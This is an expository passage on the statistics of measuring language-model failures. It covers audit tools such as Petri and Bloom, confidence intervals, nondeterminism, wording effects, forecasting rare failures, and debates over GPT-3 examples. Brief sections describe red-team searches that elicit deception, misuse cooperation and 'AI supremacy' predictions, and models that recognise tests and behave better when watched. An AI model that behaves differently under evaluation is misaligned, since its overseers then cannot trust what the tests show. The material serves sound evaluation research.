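Audit tools automate whole conversations. With Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025, a researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes in plain language what to try. An auditor model then plays the user, sets the system prompt, invents the results of any software tools, and can roll the conversation back to try something else. A judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic first ran 111 seeds against 14 models and found problems including deception and cooperation with misuse. A seed could also test for misreadings, which are less serious, by telling the auditor to ask about months without giving the year.

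Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the scenarios more realistic, because some models notice that they are being tested. In May 2026 the company handed the tool to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). The handover coincided with the release of Petri 3.0. Online notes titled *Petri* describe an audit of Claude Mythos Preview that used 362 scenarios and averaged the scores of three judge models from different companies, which should reduce the effect of any one judge's bias.

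Petri is suited to exploration, when a researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for studying a behaviour already identified. One model interprets a description of the behaviour and writes scenarios, another plays the user, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The first results covered 16 models and four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour, or 19,200 in all. One of the behaviours was going along with a user's delusions, such as a belief in telepathic contact with a pet.

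To validate Bloom, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give Claude models ten different quirks. Bloom separated the quirky version from the ordinary one in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. Claude Opus 4.1's scores as the judge had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts, though the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly in response to that model's mistakes.

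The elicitation rate depends heavily on the model that plays the user. One quirk was growing more enthusiastic as the conversation went on. Versions of the model with and without this quirk scored only about one point apart when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six when other models did. In a test of whether models favour their own work, adding one example to the instructions raised the rates. Gupta and colleagues therefore advise reporting a Bloom score with the settings that produced it.

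Bloom's usual conversations are poorly suited to the December questions. Each matched pair needs two tests that differ by exactly one word, and these conversations can't guarantee that. Bloom also allows fixed single prompts, but a simple template would be enough for those.

### Why a successful search gives no frequency

How often a failure occurs in normal use depends on what people ask as well as on how the model answers. If $u(x)$ is the share of real messages that consist of prompt $x$, and $f(x)$ is the failure rate for that prompt, the overall rate is

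$$\sum_x u(x)\, f(x)$$

A search looks for prompts with a high failure rate, $f(x)$. It reveals almost nothing about $u(x)$, the probability that a user sends a given prompt, which is practically zero for any one long prompt. A prompt that fails every time proves that the failure exists, but the overall failure rate could still be one in ten or one in a billion.

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) narrow this gap by searching for categories of prompts, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. They score each category by the average result over many of its prompts, and use a filter to mark down prompts that openly ask for bad behaviour. Across seven models, their two search methods always found categories that led to worse behaviour than those found by random sampling with the same number of prompts. In one case, questions about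 the future of technology were far more likely to produce a prediction of AI supremacy if they were in Chinese and asked for an ordered list.

A category is large enough that its share of real messages can be measured. If one message in 10,000 fell into a category and 20% of the replies failed, that category would produce one failure per 50,000 messages. The share has to come from real usage data. Rahn and colleagues trained their prompt writer on public collections of chats, which may differ from the traffic of any particular service. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures at a much larger scale from the most failure-prone prompts in a small test.

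When real failures are rare, a judge that wrongly flags good replies inflates the count. Suppose one reply in 1,000 fails and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Among 100,000 replies, it would flag at most 100 real failures and about 999 false ones, so at most about 9% of the flagged replies would be real failures. Rewarding a search for replies the judge flags makes this worse, because the search can learn to produce whatever the judge gets wrong. An early judge for *WeirdChat* counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label the transcripts the search found, then revised the judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently matched the human labels.

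Unrealistic scenarios distort the results in a less predictable direction. A contrived prompt may cause a failure that no real user would encounter, while a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Newer Claude models often showed signs of recognising Bloom's tests. In one of them, the elicitation rate rose slightly when Gupta and colleagues removed the conversations that the judge had marked as unrealistic, invalid or recognised by the model as a test.

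Real conversations can make simulated users more lifelike. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations to test how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the chats themselves. Transluce then adjusted its simulated users to match those patterns.

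## How to measure how often a failure occurs

A search can prove that a failure exists, but how often it occurs depends on the set-up. For example, without a system prompt, some Claude models gave odd answers to the December questions, but one reader got none in the Claude app. A claim such as "Claude gets these wrong 30% of the time" means little unless it specifies the model version, system prompt, settings and set of prompts.

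A product's name doesn't specify which model and settings were tested. *The Carwash Test*, Horrocks's methodology page, covers runs from March to May 2026. In that time, Mistral replaced the model in its chat app and changed the default mode from "Fast" to "Balanced", and Anthropic changed the thinking controls for Claude Opus 4.6, then reversed the change. For the last six runs, all in Microsoft Copilot, Horrocks added an instruction to ignore web searches, files and earlier conversations. He lists every run separately, which is sensible because a single rate for all of them would not describe any one product.

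*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to document each change to a test's procedure and how it affected the results. The guide covers tests of ability and excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, but the same records are useful for both.

| What to record | Why |
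|---|---|
| Exact model version and date of each run | Providers update models without changing the product's name |
| App or direct access, and any tools | An app adds instructions, and a web search may find the answer |
| System prompt and earlier turns | They may contain the date or another cue |
| Temperature, top-p, length limit and reasoning setting | They affect which replies can appear |
| Every prompt, the order of its options, and how the experimenter chose it | The rate applies only to prompts of this kind |
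| Samples per prompt, including errors and refusals | Leaving some out changes the rate |
| Definition of a failure, and who or what grades it | Graders disagree |

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) examines how much models' survey answers vary. It marks the variation as undefined when a model gives fewer than two usable replies. Recording it as zero would make a model that always refuses look perfectly consistent.

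### How much ten replies can show

If an experimenter sends one prompt ten times with fixed settings and all ten replies fail, the true failure rate could still be well below 100%. A prompt that fails 69% of the time produces ten failures in a row about 2.5% of the time, since $0.69^{10} \approx 0.025$.

The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, excludes failure rates that are too low or too high to fit the observed count. A rate is too low if it gives less than a 2.5% chance of at least as many failures as were observed, and too high if it gives less than a 2.5% chance of that many or fewer.

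| Failures | Lowest plausible rate (%) | Highest plausible rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69 | 100 |
| 7 of 10 | 35 | 93 |
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 31 |
| 70 of 100 | 60 | 79 |
| 0 of 100 | 0 | 3.6 |

Many published results use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed failure rate and $n$ the number of replies:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

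For 10 failures in 10 replies, the simple formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval, which adjusts for small samples, or a simple Bayesian one, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. For 10 failures in 10 replies, the Wilson interval starts at 72% and the exact interval at 69%, so choosing between them matters much less than avoiding the simple formula.

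With Jo's three best system prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in 17, 19 and 20 of 20 trials of the car wash question. The exact intervals are 62% to 97%, 75% to 99.9% and 83% to 100%, so there are too few trials to rank the three prompts. Without a system prompt, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials, which gives an upper limit of 17%, so the three prompts clearly had an effect on this question.

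### Differences between runs at temperature zero

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that the same prompt often gets different replies even at a temperature of zero, where in theory the reply should always be the same. The company sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

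The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer may calculate $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. A server handles several users' requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens have nearly the same score, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the model then continues the reply from a different token.

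Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, a partly optimised version of the rewritten software took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same fix in SGLang, another program for running models.

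Runs can produce different text but the same result, since a reply that says "New York City" is no worse than one that says "Queens". *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which repeated runs of the same question at temperature zero differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. Other set-ups can be much less stable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites work in which a model's overall accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points between runs.

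Setting the temperature to zero makes replies repeatable, but it can misrepresent how often a model fails. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong answer with a probability of 51% then appears every time, while one with a probability of 49% never appears. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If the probabilities for different true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1/12. Temperature zero rounds each one to 0 or 1, which raises the variance to 1/4. Rounding can also shift the mean. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the mean rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

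Experimenters should test a product at the temperature it runs at, and should draw more replies at temperature 1 than at temperature zero.

### Wording, option order and updates

Sampling the same prompt again doesn't show how the model responds to other ways of asking. When Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts that contained worked examples, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from Meta, varied by up to 76 points (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023).

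Newer models still vary, but less than older ones. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions without changing the correct answers. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful typo or spacing change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The most harmful paraphrase lowered accuracy by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. These figures are probably a little too high, because choosing the worst of several changes also captures chance variation.

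Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's correctness to such changes in wording, but they ran each prompt only once, so their figure also includes the effect of sampling. Faghih and colleagues separated the two effects by having four models answer about 400 questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times each, at a temperature of 0.7. They compared pairs of replies to the same question. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, one reply was right and the other wrong more often when the wordings differed than when they were the same. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, this happened in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings and 6.6% of pairs with the same wording. In the remaining combination, Llama 3.1 8B got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for disagreement.

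Over five attempts, using five wordings instead of one raised the chance of at least one correct reply by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points, which matters to users who reword a question after a bad answer. It also lowered the chance that all five replies were correct by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Repeatedly sampling one wording therefore overstates how consistent a model is for people who each word the question differently.

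Wording doesn't always matter much. Messing used four versions of the prompt for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. Wording explained only 2.7% of the variance of the average score, while differences between questions within a subject explained 72.2%. In a test of reply safety, the choice of grading model explained 43.8% of the variance, and the wording of the grader's instructions less than 0.5%. In that test and another on political content, standard errors that ignored such sources of variance were 53% to 70% too small.

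The balance between variation from the prompt and variation from repeated sampling also depends on what the experimenter measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that the prompt explained 36.4% of the variance in originality but only 4.2% of the variance in fluency, which in creativity research usually means the number of ideas. Repeated sampling from the same model explained 10.6% of the variance in originality and 33.7% in fluency. A small pilot that varies several things at once is therefore worth running before a large test.

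Results also vary with the order of the options. Messing cites work in which small changes to the order of the answers on MMLU moved models by up to eight places in a ranking. For a question like "Should I walk or drive?", an experimenter can reverse the order to "drive or walk" in half of the samples. If a model recommends walking 70% of the time with one order and 50% with the other (invented numbers), the average is 60% and the effect of order is 20 points.

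Changes to the model over time are harder to notice. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for testing which brands models recommend, warns that these changes look like noise in data from a single period. If someone tested the December questions in March without a date and in April with one, a model update in between could account for the whole difference. Running both versions on the same day in random order largely avoids this problem, and repeating some of the prompts a few weeks later can reveal an update.

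### More wordings or more samples

Suppose the question of interest is how often a model misreads a whole class of prompts, such as all the natural ways of asking whether mammoths were alive in December. Each wording has its own failure rate. Let $\mu$ be the mean of these rates and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. If an experimenter picks $J$ wordings at random and draws $K$ samples for each, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true mean) is

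$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{J} + \frac{\mu(1-\mu) - \sigma^2}{JK}}$$

The first term comes from the choice of wordings and the second from the sampling of replies, so more samples per wording reduce only the second. Miller derives a general version of this formula for test questions.

With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, 20 wordings with 10 samples each give

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{20} + \frac{0.25 - 0.09}{200}} = \sqrt{0.0045 + 0.0008} \approx 0.073$$

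The table compares four ways of spending the same 200 replies.

| Wordings | Samples of each | Standard error for the whole class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.073 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.035 |

An experimenter who treated the 200 replies as independent would calculate a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/200} \approx 0.035$ no matter how many wordings they used. This is correct only if every reply is to a different wording, because replies to the same wording tend to agree. In this example, two replies to the same wording both fail 34% of the time, compared with 25% for two replies to different wordings. With 20 wordings, the 95% interval around a measured rate of 50% is about 35% to 65%, wider than the 43% to 57% implied by a standard error of 0.035.

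Testing only one wording is the worst case. If that wording's failure rate is 80%, 200 samples measure it to within about six points but give very little information about the failure rate across the class, and extra samples can't fix this. Even unlimited samples of each of the 20 wordings would lower the standard error only from 0.073 to 0.067.

The experimenter won't know $\sigma$ in advance but doesn't need to. They can calculate the failure rate for each of the 20 wordings, then divide the standard deviation of those rates by $\sqrt{20}$. The resulting standard error includes both sources of error.

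Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same effect with a small mathematics model and problems written from templates. The standard deviation of the average score across tests was 2.7 points when each test had 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when each had 10 problems from each of 10 templates. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were about as wide in both cases, but the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

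Related prompts reduce precision more when they are more alike. Qiu also examined a programming test whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Differences between projects explained about 3% of the variance in a typical model's results, compared with about three quarters for the templates. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Miller found a similar range on tests with related questions, where accounting for the relationship made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large.

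Statisticians often estimate this kind of error by resampling whole groups from the data, but that fails when there is only one group. When all 40 programming tasks came from one project, none of the intervals contained the true score. Results from one wording likewise can't be used to estimate how much results would vary across other wordings. Qiu instead estimates that variation from earlier results or a small pilot. With this method, between 93% and 98% of intervals contained the true score in most of the tests where each problem counted as a single attempt.

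Miller multiplies the standard error by 1.96 to get an interval, but in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, this made the intervals too narrow for small tests with grouped questions, even after the correction for grouping. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups did well at every test size they tried. The formula for the standard error still holds for small samples, so these results are no reason to ignore the difference between wordings.

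This assumes that the chosen wordings are typical of the class. Twenty paraphrases from a language model may be too alike, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that such paraphrases can make questions easier by standardising the language. Choosing wordings by searching for ones that fail would bias the estimated failure rate upwards, even if the standard error is small.

To compare two conditions, such as a system prompt with the date and one without, the experimenter should use the same wordings in both and analyse the difference for each wording. (This is separate from using matched pairs, where the correct answer changes.) Suppose each condition has the numbers above, and the wordings' failure rates have a correlation of 0.8 between conditions. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.058, compared with 0.103 if each condition used a separate set of 20 wordings.

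### Reading the probability directly

For a one-word answer, an experimenter may be able to read the failure rate from the model's output probabilities without drawing samples. If GPT-4.1 gives "Yes" a probability of 0.97, it will answer "Yes" in about 97% of samples at a temperature of 1. Miller recommends this method where possible because it removes the sampling error. It also detects rates that a small sample would probably miss, such as 0.1%. It doesn't reduce the error from differences in wording, so the standard error in the two-level example falls only to 0.067.

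The two methods can disagree if the service uses different sampling settings. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.95 and "No" has 0.05, a top-p of 0.9 keeps only "Yes", and "No" never appears. A temperature of 0.5 would instead reduce "No" to about 0.3%. The methods can also disagree because the same answer can start in several ways, such as "Yes", "yes" or "They were", and a calculation that includes only one of them will give too low a rate.

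A larger problem arises when the answer isn't the first word. A model that reasons before it answers could reach either answer through too many different sequences of reasoning for anyone to add up their probabilities. Forcing the reply to begin with the answer lets us read the probability directly, but it removes the reasoning and so measures a different behaviour.

Jones and colleagues had three ways to measure how often models gave dangerous instructions. They could get the probability of one exact sentence with a single calculation, but this excluded the same instructions worded differently. They could get the probability of a key word just as quickly, but it applied only if the model had already written the start of the sentence. Drawing many replies and checking each one for the key word came closest to what they wanted to measure, but took far more computation.

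The scoring method can make a model seem more sensitive to wording than it is. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. Much of the variation between templates came from scoring answers by probability or by strict text matching, which can reject correct answers phrased in unexpected ways. When a language model judged the replies instead, the variation fell substantially and the ranking of the models became more consistent. Judge models also make mistakes, so using one isn't always the better way to score replies.

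A simple check is to use both methods on a few prompts. If the direct probability of "Yes" is 0.90, then 200 samples should contain about 180 "Yes" replies, give or take eight. A count of 150 would mean the two methods are measuring different things or using different settings.

### Failures too rare to count

When no failures appear in $n$ independent replies, the upper limit of the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about $3.7/n$. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million replies would therefore take about 3.7 million replies without a failure. A popular service could still produce a failure this rare many times a day.

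The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues uses the fact that prompts which haven't failed yet can still differ greatly in how likely they are to fail. They measure each test prompt's failure probability, either directly or by repeated sampling, and study how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, they assume that

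$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. This follows from a standard statistical model of extreme values, and on suitable axes it gives a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

For example, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1% (invented numbers). The value of $-\log Q$, using natural logarithms, falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a factor of 0.75. Each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by 0.75 again:

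| Share of prompts above the probability | Failure probability (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1 |

A test of 1,000 prompts, with one reply to each, would probably have shown no failures. But among 100,000 prompts, the worst prompt is forecast to fail about once in 50 replies.

The same curve can also be used to estimate the chance of at least one failure among all the replies,

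$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the failure probability of prompt $i$. Small probabilities add up quickly. If each of 10,000 prompts had a failure probability of only 0.01%, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the values of $\log(-\log p_i)$ for all the test prompts, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also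 underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

Those probabilities were for specific sentences. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

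The method forecasts from a line determined by ten values, so a different set of test prompts could give quite a different forecast. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, far short of the billions of messages that popular services handle. The test prompts must also come from the same source as the future ones. A thousand questions about mammoths and presidents could help forecast the worst case among 100,000 more questions of that kind, but not among everything people ask a chat model.

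## What a single example can and cannot show

Most people hear about failures like these from screenshots rather than measured rates. Someone who posts a chatbot's advice to walk to the car wash may be claiming that the model can make this mistake, that it often does, that it does so for a particular reason, or that it is unable to work out the right answer. A genuine screenshot proves the first claim but is much weaker evidence for the other three.

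### One run and ten runs of the car wash question

In February 2026, Opper AI, a company that sells access to many models through one service, asked 53 of them the 50-metre car wash question. It used no system prompt, made each model choose between "drive" and "walk", and required a reason. Each model answered once, then ten more times in a second test. In the first test, 11 models chose driving, but only five of those did so in all ten later runs.

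| Model | Single run | Right in ten later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Right | 10 |
| GLM-5 | Right | 8 |
| GPT-5 | Right | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Right | 5 |
| Sonar Pro | Right | 4 |
| Sonar | Right | 0 |
| GLM-4.7 | Wrong | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wrong | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Wrong | 0 |

Sonar did better than GLM-4.7 in the single run but worse across the ten later runs. Ten of the 42 models that failed at first got the question right at least once afterwards.

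Across all the models, the single run gave 11 right answers out of 53 (21%), close to the later runs' 106 out of 530 (20%). So 53 single answers can estimate an average quite accurately and still mislead about any one model whose success rate is well away from 0% and 100%.

Some of the right answers also came with absurd reasons. Sonar and Sonar Pro, two models from the search company Perplexity, gave the reason that walking burns calories and producing food takes energy, so a 50-metre walk pollutes more than the drive. In the later runs, Sonar gave the same reason every time, but its answer was "walk". Because this reason appeared with both answers, it can't explain why the model gave one rather than the other. Even a transcript that includes the model's reasons is therefore poor evidence of what caused its answer.

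Zero correct answers in ten runs is compatible with a success rate of up to about 31%, so Opper's conclusion that the right answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models with that score is too strong. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recommended driving in all 20 of Jo's trials with the longest system prompt. In one of Opper's runs, it noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose walking.

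Opper had a survey company ask 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% said "drive". (By Opper's own counts, 46 of the 53 models did worse than that, not 48 as its page says.) Opper likens the survey result to GPT-5's seven out of ten. But each person answered only once, so perhaps most people would always say "drive", and the rest would always say "walk" or had tapped a button without reading, whereas GPT-5 gave both answers itself. Few people would infer from one person's "walk" that this person doesn't know how a car wash works.

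### How selection weakens an example

Suppose a model fails on some question either 90% of the time or only 5% of the time, and we don't know which. We ask once and it fails. That result is

$$\frac{0.90}{0.05} = 18$$

times as probable under the higher rate. If the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the higher one now has a probability of 95%. One example can therefore be fairly good evidence that a failure is common, provided that nobody selected it.

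Now suppose 100 people ask the question, and one of them posts a failure if there is any failure to post. What we observe is that a post exists, and the ratio becomes

$$\frac{1 - 0.10^{100}}{1 - 0.95^{100}} \approx \frac{1}{0.994} \approx 1.006$$

A post is almost certain under either rate, so seeing one raises the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 50.1%. The evidence gets weaker quickly as the number of attempts grows.

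| People who asked | How far a posted failure favours the 90% rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 5 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 30 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.006 to 1 |

Readers of a viral post almost never know which row of the table applies to it. The same problem arises when one person tries 100 different prompts and posts the one that failed. In that case, readers also learn nothing about the other 99 prompts.

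Selection can also make a model look better than it is. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3*, a forum thread from the model's early days, points out that the software made it easy to undo a reply and try again. Users could retry until they liked a reply and share only the interesting transcripts, and the most striking of those spread furthest. One participant had begun noting every retry and including some failed runs, which at least lets readers estimate how much selection took place.

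### The 2020 examples against GPT-3

The best-documented argument over such examples began with *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an August 2020 essay in MIT Technology Review by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In one of its six examples, someone absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained suit trousers go to court in a bathing suit.

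Marcus and Davis (2020) list their complete results in a separate document, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They graded 157 runs as 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed replies. They had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, dropped the ones it continued sensibly, and kept no record of them. They describe their counts as "essentially meaningless".

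The list also includes results that the essay left out. GPT-3 was given most prompts twice, once at temperature zero and once at 0.7. The essay printed GPT-3's suggestion to saw a door in half so that a dining table would fit through the doorway. At the other setting, GPT-3 suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis graded as a success. The essay also printed a response in which a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette drifted into the founding of a cremation association. The other response stayed on the subject and passed. So for at least two of the essay's six examples, GPT-3 had also given a passing response to the same prompt. Those examples still prove that GPT-3 could fail, but they are poor evidence that it was unable to respond correctly.

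Another difficulty is that GPT-3 was continuing a story, not answering a question. When a narrator mentions sniffing a drink and smelling nothing, the drink usually turns out to be harmful, so a death fits the story. GPT-3 may have misread the genre without treating grape juice as a poison. All four grape juice runs on the list included hints of harm, so the misreading was at least consistent.

Marcus and Davis anticipated that critics would reword their prompts, and they reworded one themselves. When they presented the grape juice story as a choice between a dangerous mixture and a safe one, GPT-3 chose "safe", though random guessing between two options would do so half the time. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer. This is their best argument, and it doesn't depend on how common the failures are or on what the model knows. A user with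 a real question doesn't have the answer yet, so they can't pick the wording that leads to it.

But the essay goes further and concludes that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more". Its examples can't establish that.

The writer Gwern Branwen, who had experimented extensively with GPT-3, replied that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A failure might come from a badly written prompt, too few worked examples or unsuitable settings. In a comment in the replication thread, he added that some of the errors being shared came from runs at temperature zero and might have been rare at other settings.

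Taken strictly, the maxim means that no evidence could ever show that a model lacks an ability, because there is always another prompt to try. A more reasonable version is that showing a model lacks an ability takes far more evidence than showing it has one. If a model fails across many wordings, even with worked examples and room to reason, the knowledge is probably missing. One failed prompt is very weak evidence of that.

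### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long separated competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A good speller who mistypes a word hasn't forgotten how to spell it. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. He argued that a machine's failure, like a person's, may reflect superficial limits on performance rather than a lack of competence, and that a fair comparison has to put both under similar limits.

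A right answer can be as misleading about a model's competence as a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose driving in Opper's test but did so reliably with a better prompt, a clear case of poor performance despite competence. Models can also answer correctly without competence. Sonar Pro chose driving on the basis of calorie calculations, and GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash question right in Li and colleagues' probability tests but failed most similar questions.

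Defenders of a model can abuse this distinction by blaming any failure on performance. They should have to name the limit that caused the failure and show that the model succeeds when it is removed. This explanation held for the questions about primes and flight routes, where most of the errors disappeared once the model could reason before it answered.

Whether performance or competence matters more depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model tomorrow should care about its performance with their own prompts and settings. Competence matters more to a developer who wants to know whether changing the prompt could fix the problem or the model needs more training.

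### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published an essay in *The Economist* with questions he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. They asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, and it answered toast and fruit. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless" because it gave no sign of knowing that it didn't know.

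Sejnowski (2022), in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, repeated two of the questions. GPT-3 again invented answers when the prompt introduced it only as a highly intelligent question-answering bot. He then added one sentence specifying that the bot would reply "Nonsense" to questions that were nonsense. GPT-3 gave that reply to both questions and still answered correctly that the 1992 Olympics were in Barcelona.

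This shows that GPT-3 could give answers other than the invented ones, but three questions are too few to show how well it told sense from nonsense. With a slightly broader instruction that also covered questions without a clear answer, it called "How tall is an ant?" nonsense because ants vary in size.

Davis (2022) tested a similar prompt, in which the model was to answer "yo be real" to nonsense. He suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. To check, he added "I don't know" as a third permitted reply and reported every question he ran with the new prompt. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to the meaningful question of whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and "I don't know" when asked whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco. Of the seven questions it did answer, it got five right. Davis concluded that it did better than chance but wasn't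 reliable.

Bayes' rule suggests how both sides could be partly right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a warning the odds that a question is nonsense are 1 to 10,000, and that the words of the bridge question favour nonsense by 100 to 1. The odds afterwards are

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{100}{1} = \frac{1}{100}$$

and the model answers as if the question made sense. A prompt that mentions nonsense might raise the starting odds to 1 to 2. The same evidence then gives 50 to 1, and the model objects.

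Hofstadter's best reply would be that a person needs no warning. For anyone who understands what bridges and countries are, the evidence against moving a bridge across Egypt is more like a million to one, which is enough to overcome even the low starting odds. On this account, the new prompts showed that GPT-3 was somewhat sensitive to nonsense, but less so than a person. Sejnowski suggests that GPT-3 may instead have been, in effect, playing along with a game. Neither Hofstadter's transcripts nor Sejnowski's are enough to decide between these explanations.

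The particular questions soon stopped working as a test, because by the end of 2022 users were reporting that ChatGPT handled them without a special prompt. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* quotes Hofstadter as saying in 2023 that he would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and that this showed he was naive. The wider problem has lasted longer, as GPT-5.4's results on BullshitBench show.

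### Retesting old failures

Marcus had published a similar list of failures by GPT-2 in January 2020. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* describes an early attempt to reproduce them on GPT-3, which had handled all the prompts well so far. The blogger Scott Alexander ran a fuller test in 2022, described in *My Bet*. He tried nine of GPT-2's failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and counted five to seven right answers, depending on how strictly he graded. He also gave the newer version credit for 4.5 of the six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in the 2020 essay.

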